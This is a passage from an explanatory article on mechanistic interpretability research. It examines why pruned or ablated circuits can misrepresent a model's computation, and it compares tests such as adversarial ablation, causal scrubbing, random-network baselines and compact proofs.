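The full model, one of the larger sparse ones, was right 89% of the time with names of different genders and 81% with names of the same gender, so it must rely mostly on something like the good rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs found circuits that reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave the right answer a probability close to zero when the names had the same gender, as the bad rule would.

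The sentences used in the search couldn't distinguish the two rules. Adding same-gender sentences would fix this, but the researcher has to think of the right test. The full model's accuracy also drops slightly on same-gender sentences, so the bad rule may have some influence there. Even then, a circuit that contains only the bad rule would be misleading, because that rule would be only a minor influence in the full model.

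### Normalisation amplifies what is left

One cause of misleading circuits is amplification by LayerNorm, which Zhang's clamp prevented in vision transformers. Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 to the signal for "she", for a total of 10, and LayerNorm divides this by 50, so a signal of 0.2 reaches the output. A circuit that keeps only five of these nodes has a total of 0.5. If deleting everything else reduces the divisor to 1, the output signal is 0.5, more than twice as strong as in the full model, even though 95% of the nodes that contributed to it are gone.

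Drori confirmed that activations before the final LayerNorm were smaller in the pruned models, so LayerNorm amplified them more. He then froze LayerNorm's divisors at their values in the full model on the same text. In the example above, this would reduce the circuit's signal to 0.5/50 = 0.01, and the search would need many more nodes. With the divisors frozen, Drori's circuits did become much larger at the same loss.

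Amplification also improved the accuracy of masked random networks. When Zhou and colleagues scaled up the surviving weights in each layer to make up for the deleted ones, one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 65.3% to 76.3%, close to the trained network's 78.3%.

Freezing the divisors had mixed effects on whether circuits followed the good rule. In the model with 3,072 residual channels, the circuits did better on same-gender sentences. To Drori's surprise, they did worse in the model with 1,024 channels. He tuned the search settings once for each combination of model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so the difference might come from lucky or unlucky settings. Still, preventing amplification isn't enough to guarantee a faithful circuit.

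### Deletions that cancel out

A circuit can also look complete because the parts outside it cancel one another. Suppose the model chooses "her" when a score is positive and "his" when it is negative. Part A adds 3, part B subtracts 3 and part C adds 1. A circuit with only C gives the same score as the full model, but A and B are far from irrelevant:

| A | B | Score with C kept |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 1 |
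| deleted | deleted | 1 |
| kept | deleted | 4 |
| deleted | kept | −2 |

Ordinary faithfulness tests check only the case in which A and B are both deleted. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on splitting models into parts argues that a search over a very large network can find deletions whose effects cancel to produce the desired answer. The commenter suspected that recent work on circuits of neurons has the same problem but hadn't checked. Arora and colleagues' method leaves less room for such cancellation because it ranks neurons by their estimated importance instead of optimising which ones to delete, but it also deletes everything outside the circuit at once.

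### When the score prefers the worse circuit

These problems also occur outside Drori's small models. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took published circuits from ordinary language models and swapped some of their parts for others to make many circuits of equal size. They then compared each circuit's faithfulness score with its accuracy on new prompts. For indirect object identification, an answer counted as right if it matched the full model's. For a task in which the model completes a date range, any later year counted as right. When they measured accuracy, they always replaced the signals outside the circuit with values from another prompt.

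The table shows how often the faithfulness score preferred the less accurate circuit in these two tasks:

| What replaces the missing signals in the faithfulness test | Indirect objects | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| values from another prompt | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| averages | 24.7% | 6.2% |
| zeros | 19.5% | 53.4% |

When replacing the missing parts with zeros led to the wrong choice of circuit in the date task, the chosen circuit gave a valid later year about 26 percentage points less often than the alternative. Wrong choices also occurred among circuits found by four automatic search methods. Part of the advantage of using values from another prompt is built in, because the accuracy measure also uses them. But the size of the differences suggests that many small, "faithful" circuits depend on the values a researcher puts in place of the missing parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also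 describes earlier work in which seemingly minor changes to the ablation method greatly affected faithfulness.

Geng and colleagues think this happens because the remaining parts receive inputs they don't normally get, which would also explain why Drori's nodes changed their roles. In 100 cases where the score ranked the worse circuit higher, they restored some of the full model's original signals, and the ranking reversed in 96 of them. The same restorations also worked on prompts that weren't used to choose them. However, they tried up to 50 restorations for each case, so some reversals may have been luck.

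Drori replaced the missing activations with zeros because zeros usually gave smaller circuits than averages did. In hindsight, he thinks averages might have been more faithful, although the pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues used averages, so Drori's results don't show how often their circuits have these faults.

### Random and adversarial deletions

The commenter proposes deleting the parts outside the circuit in many different combinations. If those parts don't matter, the answer should stay the same whichever of them are present. In the example with A and B, keeping B and deleting A changes the answer, so both parts belong in the circuit. Testing this way should also remove the need to freeze LayerNorm, since a circuit that needs amplification will fail when other parts are present.

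Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use this approach. They give each part an importance g between 0 and 1 and multiply the part by a number m, which can lie anywhere in the range

g ≤ m ≤ 1

A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Ordinary ablation sets m equal to g for every part. Stochastic ablation picks each m at random from its range, and adversarial ablation uses gradient ascent to look for the most damaging values.

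Random values of m can miss a problem when many small effects cancel. Suppose 100 parts outside the circuit each add 0.03 to the score and another 100 each subtract 0.03, while the circuit adds 1. With random values of m, the score nearly always stays between 0.6 and 1.4. An adversary can lower the score to −2 by removing all the positive parts and keeping all the negative ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a language model with 67 million weights. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Given "The princess lost", the full model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for one circuit using ordinary ablation and another using random and adversarial ablation:

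| Test | Circuit of 6 pieces (ordinary search) | Circuit of 150 pieces (random and adversarial search) |
|---|---|---|
| everything else deleted | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| random deletions | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| adversarial deletions | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit is excellent by ordinary standards, and it gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does. But it does not account for the parts of the model that favour other words or the parts that suppress them. A search that used only random deletions found a 14-piece circuit, which also fell below 0.0005 in the adversarial test, so random deletions may not be enough.

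However, the six pieces nearly match the two strongest routes in the larger circuit. One route carries the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The same six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost". The small circuit is therefore a partial summary of the computation, and treating it as complete is misleading.

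Another example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows how ordinary ablation can hide a necessary step. The model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". Removing certain outputs of its second attention block lowers this to 0.015. When they removed the same outputs from the circuit for this task and deleted everything outside the circuit, the probability stayed at about 1. When they used adversarial deletions instead, it fell to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

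An adversary can also be so strong that it breaks even a good circuit by adding up tiny, irrelevant effects. One safeguard is to make it use a single pattern of deletions for a whole batch of text, so that it can't exploit the noise in each sentence separately. The tests in the table used only four steps of gradient ascent, so a longer search might lower the 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't settled how much robustness a good explanation needs, but they suggest that a circuit should at least withstand the deletions researchers are likely to make in practice.

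### Is sparse training at fault?

Drori blames the pruning algorithm and says that his results reveal little about whether sparse training is promising. Two other findings support judging sparse training separately from the pruning algorithm. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested single weights in Drori's own models without first finding a circuit, and could explain more of them in the sparse model than in the dense one. Gao and colleagues found a bracket circuit that predicted mistakes the unpruned model made, which would be unlikely if the model did not use that circuit.

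It is harder to say what a faithful circuit in these models should contain. Drori ranked nodes by how much the loss rises when each is ablated, then checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit he examined did badly, but many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and had no obvious meaning. He suspects they mainly keep activations in their normal range, so he isn't convinced a circuit has to include them.

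Attribution graphs map how strongly a model's parts influence one another on a particular input. Drori expects them to be more faithful than pruned circuits, because researchers don't choose the parts in them by directly minimising the task's loss. However, researchers often build these graphs with cross-layer transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a model's MLP blocks with sparse activations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a toy model with a known mechanism, these transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same answers.

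Drori's criticism applies most strongly to the claim that sparse models have smaller circuits, because that claim depends on the search method. He proposes repeating the comparison with a search that rewards faithfulness as well as small size. Both kinds of model would probably need larger circuits, and the sparse model's advantage could shrink or grow.

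## What would show that a representation is understood?

Many circuit studies rest on an argument from deletion. A researcher describes one part of a network, deletes everything else and finds that the network still does its task. The argument is that if the task needs nothing outside that part, the description captures how the network represents what the task requires.

A successful deletion shows that the part is enough for the task, but other parts might be enough too, and the network might normally use several of them together. Drori's nonsense circuit is an extreme case, since the full model doesn't do that task at all. The argument can also fail when the described part is active in the full network and keeps its usual role.

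### Two copies of one input

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a very small example. A network has one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

If we delete either A or B by setting it to 0, the other unit still gives the right output. So {A} and {B} are both sufficient circuits, and both are minimal, because with no units left the output is always 0. But the network combines the two units, so neither circuit is the mechanism.

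Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, since both have one unit. No other rule that treats A and B alike can choose between them either, because swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged. We can tell the explanations apart by changing one unit at a time:

| Input | Change | Full network | Circuit {A} predicts | Circuit {B} predicts | Circuit {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
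| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units is right every time. *Dead Salmons* describes this using identifiability, a concept from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if a researcher's tests leave exactly one best candidate. Here, deletion alone leaves three perfect candidates, and the single-unit changes leave one. If some candidate passes every test, adding tests can only shorten the list. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which changes will separate the candidates.

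### Switching parts off and on

The last row of the table also shows a weakness of single ablations. When X is 1, switching off either A or B alone has no effect, so a researcher who tries only these two ablations would conclude that neither unit matters.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, studied when this happens. They compared two kinds of test. Noising runs the model on a normal prompt and replaces some signals with their values from an altered prompt that has a different answer. Denoising runs the model on the altered prompt and puts back some of the normal signals. What each test finds depends on how a component combines its inputs:

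| The component responds | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| only if all its inputs are present (AND) | every input | not every input |
| if any input is present (OR) | not every input | every input |
| in proportion to their sum (ADDER) | every input | every input |

Running both the noising and denoising tests finds all the connections and sorts them by type. Connections that only noising finds belong to ANDs, and those that only denoising finds belong to ORs. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same scheme. The sorting works only if the two tests are equally strict, since otherwise one may miss an ADDER connection that the other finds.

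Most automatic searches use noising. Suppose such a search deletes parts one after another and keeps a part only if deleting it does harm. In the example with A and B, it deletes whichever unit it tries first and keeps the other, so the order of testing determines which unit ends up in the circuit.

Testing whether {A} is also necessary would catch this mistake, because B still gives the right answers without A. But testing only for necessity can miss parts of a circuit. Suppose a network reports a dog only if it detects both fur and a tail. Removing the fur detector is enough to make it fail, so the smallest "necessary" circuit leaves out the tail detector. Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that, in general, the smallest sufficient circuit needs only one input to each OR, and the smallest circuit whose removal breaks the task needs only one input to each AND.

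In the experiments on language models, ORs typically joined backup routes for the same function, while ANDs often joined different functions that the task needs.

### Two circuits that pass both tests

Real models can have very different circuits that are each sufficient and necessary. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such circuits in GPT-2 Small, using the task in which the model reads that Tom gave a book to someone and has to name Anna as the recipient. They treated the model as a graph with about 32,500 connections between its attention heads, MLP blocks, input and output, and trained an on/off switch for each connection. The training rewarded small circuits that could do the task alone and whose removal made the rest of the model fail. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

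| Circuit | Connections | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Accuracy of the model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| second | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

Guessing between the two names gives 50% accuracy. The circuits share only 96 connections, while two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Their components overlap more, since 64% of the components that either circuit uses appear in both. So the circuits differ mainly in how they connect those components.

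Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second one's 1,289 connections in place, yet the model fails, so these circuits aren't simply two copies of a mechanism like A and B. Some of the 96 shared connections may be essential. The second circuit may also work only when the rest of the model is inactive, in which case the search may have created part of that circuit's ability. Chen, Jin and colleagues believe that both circuits are active during normal operation, but accuracy after deletion can't establish this.

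Repeating the search 20 times produced circuits with about 930 connections on average, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Without the penalty for reuse, the number of connections common to all the circuits rose to 20.

### Three connections

With only those 11 connections, the model still got over 90% of the answers right. Chen, Jin and colleagues cut them down further to a chain of three. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to an attention head near the end of the model, and then to the output. With only this chain, the model got 86.7% of the answers right.

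The chain is very unlikely to be how the model normally reads the sentence. It includes no connection that determines where the attention head attends, so the head should give every word the same weight. The head could get the right answer by making each name it copies less likely. Tom appears twice and Anna once, so this would lower Tom's probability more than Anna's. But this rule would fail on sentences that mention the receiver more often than the giver.

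Removing any one of the three connections from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. This is puzzling, because cutting a chain once should stop it from working. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed all three connections from circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they excluded the three from the search instead, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. But when they ran separate searches on sentences that name the giver first and sentences that name the receiver first, they found accurate circuits without any of the three.

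### Do the search methods create the variety?

Chen, Jin and colleagues replaced deleted signals with zeros and trained the switches to get the task right, and either choice could produce circuits that the model doesn't use.

In the example with A and B, the result depends on using zero as the replacement value. Suppose we instead replace B with its value on a randomly chosen input, and 0 and 1 are equally likely. When X is 0, B is 1 half the time, which makes the output wrong. Circuit {A} then fails on a quarter of all trials, and so does {B} when we replace A in the same way. These failures reveal that each circuit is missing a unit.

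Chen, Jin and colleagues tested two other search methods on the same task. ACDC deletes connections one at a time and does not train switches. Its runs differed only in the order it tested the attention heads within each layer. Edge Pruning trains switches but replaces deleted signals with values from an altered prompt.

| Method | Setting | Average connections per circuit | Connections found in every run |
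|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | deleted signals become zero | 2,195 | 302 (14%) |
| ACDC | deleted signals come from an altered prompt | 353 | 174 (49%) |
| Edge Pruning | must choose the right name | 320 | 35 (11%) |
| Edge Pruning | must match the model's probabilities for all words | 499 | 226 (45%) |

The percentages are shares of the average circuit. Zero ablation and a narrow goal both make the circuits vary much more, so they probably explain a good deal of the disagreement between the original circuits. They don't explain all of it, because even in the more demanding settings about half of a typical circuit is missing from at least one other run. Trained switches can't be the only cause either, since ACDC has none. But the half that recurs is evidence of a common core, at least for each method, which wasn't apparent from the 11 shared connections.

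Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue that we should expect variety because so many circuits are possible. There are 161,700 ways to choose three connections out of 100. If the circuits' outputs fall into only 1,000 distinguishable groups, at least one group contains 162 or more circuits. Some circuits must therefore behave alike, but they could all be equally bad. The paper's proof assumes that the circuits stay close to the full model and that the effects of connections roughly add up.

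### Every explanation of a tiny network

In a small enough network, researchers can test every possible circuit instead of relying on a search. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

One study found 85 circuits that each do the task perfectly when the rest of the network is deleted. It also found an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical operations, or about 45,500 interpretations in total.

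A neuron that adds two binary inputs, giving an activation of 0, 1 or 2, can be interpreted in several ways. It computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. Both labels fit its activations, but both leave out that it carries a sum. The large number of interpretations therefore comes partly from requiring every neuron to represent a yes-or-no value.

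Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. To test each match, they replaced the neurons' activations with values from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. This is stricter than deleting neurons because it tests what they represent. Still, 159 ways of mapping an algorithm onto the network passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

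When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained a network on more logical operations at once, up to about four. Language models are much larger but also have many more tasks, so we can't infer from these results how ambiguous their circuits are. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so a wrong explanation can easily pass as correct.

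### Choosing between circuits by score

When several circuits seem to work, researchers usually prefer the one with the highest faithfulness score. But Geng and colleagues found that the score can be higher for the worse of two equally large circuits. Their study also included ten small networks with known mechanisms. In one of them, researchers who replaced missing signals with zeros would have chosen an altered version over the true mechanism 72% of the time. In those cases, the altered version matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often on new inputs. When the missing signals were replaced with values from other prompts, the error rate was 1%.

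The problem is usually less severe for circuits found by automatic searches in ordinary language models. With values from other prompts, the worse circuit got the better score in 13–24% of pairs, depending on the search method, but the average loss was at most two percentage points. Two other common scores had similar error rates, so switching to one of them wouldn't solve the problem.

On nearly all the tasks, Geng and colleagues judge a circuit by how often it matches the full model's answers on new prompts, including the model's mistakes. For ordinary language models, this doesn't tell us which circuit is closer to the real mechanism, because the circuit that matches most often could still reach those answers in a different way from the model.

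### Checking the intermediate steps

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if the intermediate activations it predicts also match the model's at every layer. By the standard of explanatory faithfulness, an explanation that sets B to 0 is wrong whenever X is 1, because B is then 1 in the real network. Some of the nodes in Drori's circuits would fail for the same reason.

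Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test intermediate steps by experiment. The researcher first states exactly what each part of the network is supposed to represent. Suppose the input is three numbers, and the hypothesis is that

- unit A checks whether the first number is above 3,
- unit B checks whether the second number is above 3,
- unit D checks whether A or B said yes, and
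- unit C doesn't matter.

If this is right, we can run the network on (5, 6, 7) but give A the activation it would have on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both cases. We can give C its activation from any input. When computing A's activation, we can also replace the second and third numbers, since A shouldn't depend on them. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that the hypothesis allows, choosing them at random and working back from the output to the input. If the network's performance drops, some part carries information that the hypothesis left out.

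The method would reject {A} in the earlier example. Under that hypothesis, B doesn't matter, so the test replaces B's value with its value on a random input, and the output is often wrong. Redwood Research prefers this replacement to zeros or averages because it keeps a part's activations in their usual range and removes only their link to the current input.

The researchers tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. One of their hypotheses was that two attention heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it has been opened. The method can test all of these claims together, including the claim that the model's other parts add nothing important.

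A vague hypothesis can still pass. If it describes the whole network as one step from input to output, it allows no replacements, so it passes for every network. The test also checks only which inputs are equivalent for a given part, and Redwood Research acknowledges that this doesn't rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

Explanatory faithfulness has a similar problem, since a complete list of a network's weights predicts every activation exactly without helping anyone understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore connect understanding with compression. A good explanation is much shorter than the data it accounts for, although they note that a compressed file usually isn't easier to understand than the original. They also argue that a model has one ideal explanation in terms of its own internal structure. Méloux and colleagues' results show that common tests may be unable to identify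 that explanation, but they don't refute the claim.

### New inputs and random networks

Two explanations that make the same predictions for every input in an experiment may differ on new inputs, as Drori's two rules for choosing "him" or "her" did when both names had the same gender. Correctly predicting an unexpected result is especially good evidence, as when Gao and colleagues' account of bracket counting predicted errors on long lists, though several explanations may still make the same prediction.

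Another useful check is to apply the same method to a network that has learned nothing. *Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

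The paper proposes comparing a result with results from B networks that have random weights:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A comparison with 20 random networks can't give a p-value below 1/21, just under 0.05. In one test, probes used each layer of BERT, a language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. The probes did better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they clearly better than probes on the same layer of 100 random copies. Words such as "terrible" already indicate sentiment, and a random network can pass that information along. The probes' success therefore didn't show that training had taught the model to represent sentiment.

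For circuits, the same comparison would show how much of a result the search alone can produce, since Ramanujan and colleagues found accurate classifiers inside random networks. *MechRL* also checks whether a circuit contains the components found in earlier studies. Its circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 contained 11 of the 12. It is encouraging that different methods agree, though the earlier studies could have missed backup routes too.

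### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

An experiment can test only some of the possible inputs and replacements, while a mathematical proof can cover them all. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) used proofs to measure how well an explanation accounts for a model's accuracy.

Suppose a network has to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. We could prove how accurate the network is by running it on all of them, without understanding how it works.

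Suppose we know that the network attends to the largest number and copies it to the output. We could check that the larger number gets a sufficiently higher attention score in each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, and that copying works for each of the 64 numbers. This takes about 2,000 small checks instead of 16.8 million runs. The guarantee will probably be weaker, because the proof has to allow for the worst results of all the checks occurring together, even if no input produces that combination. If the network's real accuracy is 99%, the short proof might guarantee only 90%.

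A good explanation lets researchers prove a better guarantee with the same computation, or the same guarantee with less. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, describes these two goals as accuracy and simplicity. A program called a verifier takes the model's weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case guarantee. It can do this for any explanation researchers can put into a suitable form, however they found it.

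Gross and colleagues tried various proof strategies on 151 small transformers. Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, as expected. The researchers also counted how many numbers each proof had to take from the model because the explanation didn't account for them. Proofs that left more unexplained tended to be longer, although the researchers call this correlation only "suggestive".

In a proof about the full network, we can't simply delete the parts that an explanation leaves out. To prove that Y equals X in the example with A and B, we have to show that A copies X and that B is 0 whenever X is 0, because otherwise B could switch the output on. When X is 1, A alone guarantees the right output, so we can ignore B. An equally short proof could use B instead of A. Proofs therefore prevent some omissions but don't always identify a unique mechanism.

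Compact proofs are hard to apply to large models. The networks in this study were small, and a proof needs a precise definition of success. That is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but difficult for writing a good summary. For now, compact proofs are most useful as a standard for what a complete explanation should be able to do.

### Settling for a partial explanation

An explanation that lets us predict or control a model may be useful even if another would work equally well. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Repeated searches for Zhang's class circuits found somewhat different nodes, but the circuits still showed which deleted weights to restore.

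A complete explanation may also be too long for anyone to follow. *Dead Salmons* cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a few interacting parts. Bushnaq and colleagues' six-piece circuit failed under adversarial ablation, but its two main routes are much easier to understand than the 150 pieces of the more robust circuit.

Researchers who want to find a model's true algorithm can object that a convenient summary isn't enough. *Dead Salmons* allows for this goal but points out that these researchers are the ones who most need tests that can single out one explanation. Until such tests exist, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of choosing one. For the network with two units, this would mean reporting after the deletion test that either unit is enough.

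Gaps in understanding matter more for some purposes than for others. Someone who knows only about A can predict the output on every normal input and can produce that output by setting A to 1. But if they delete A to prevent that output entirely, B will still produce it.
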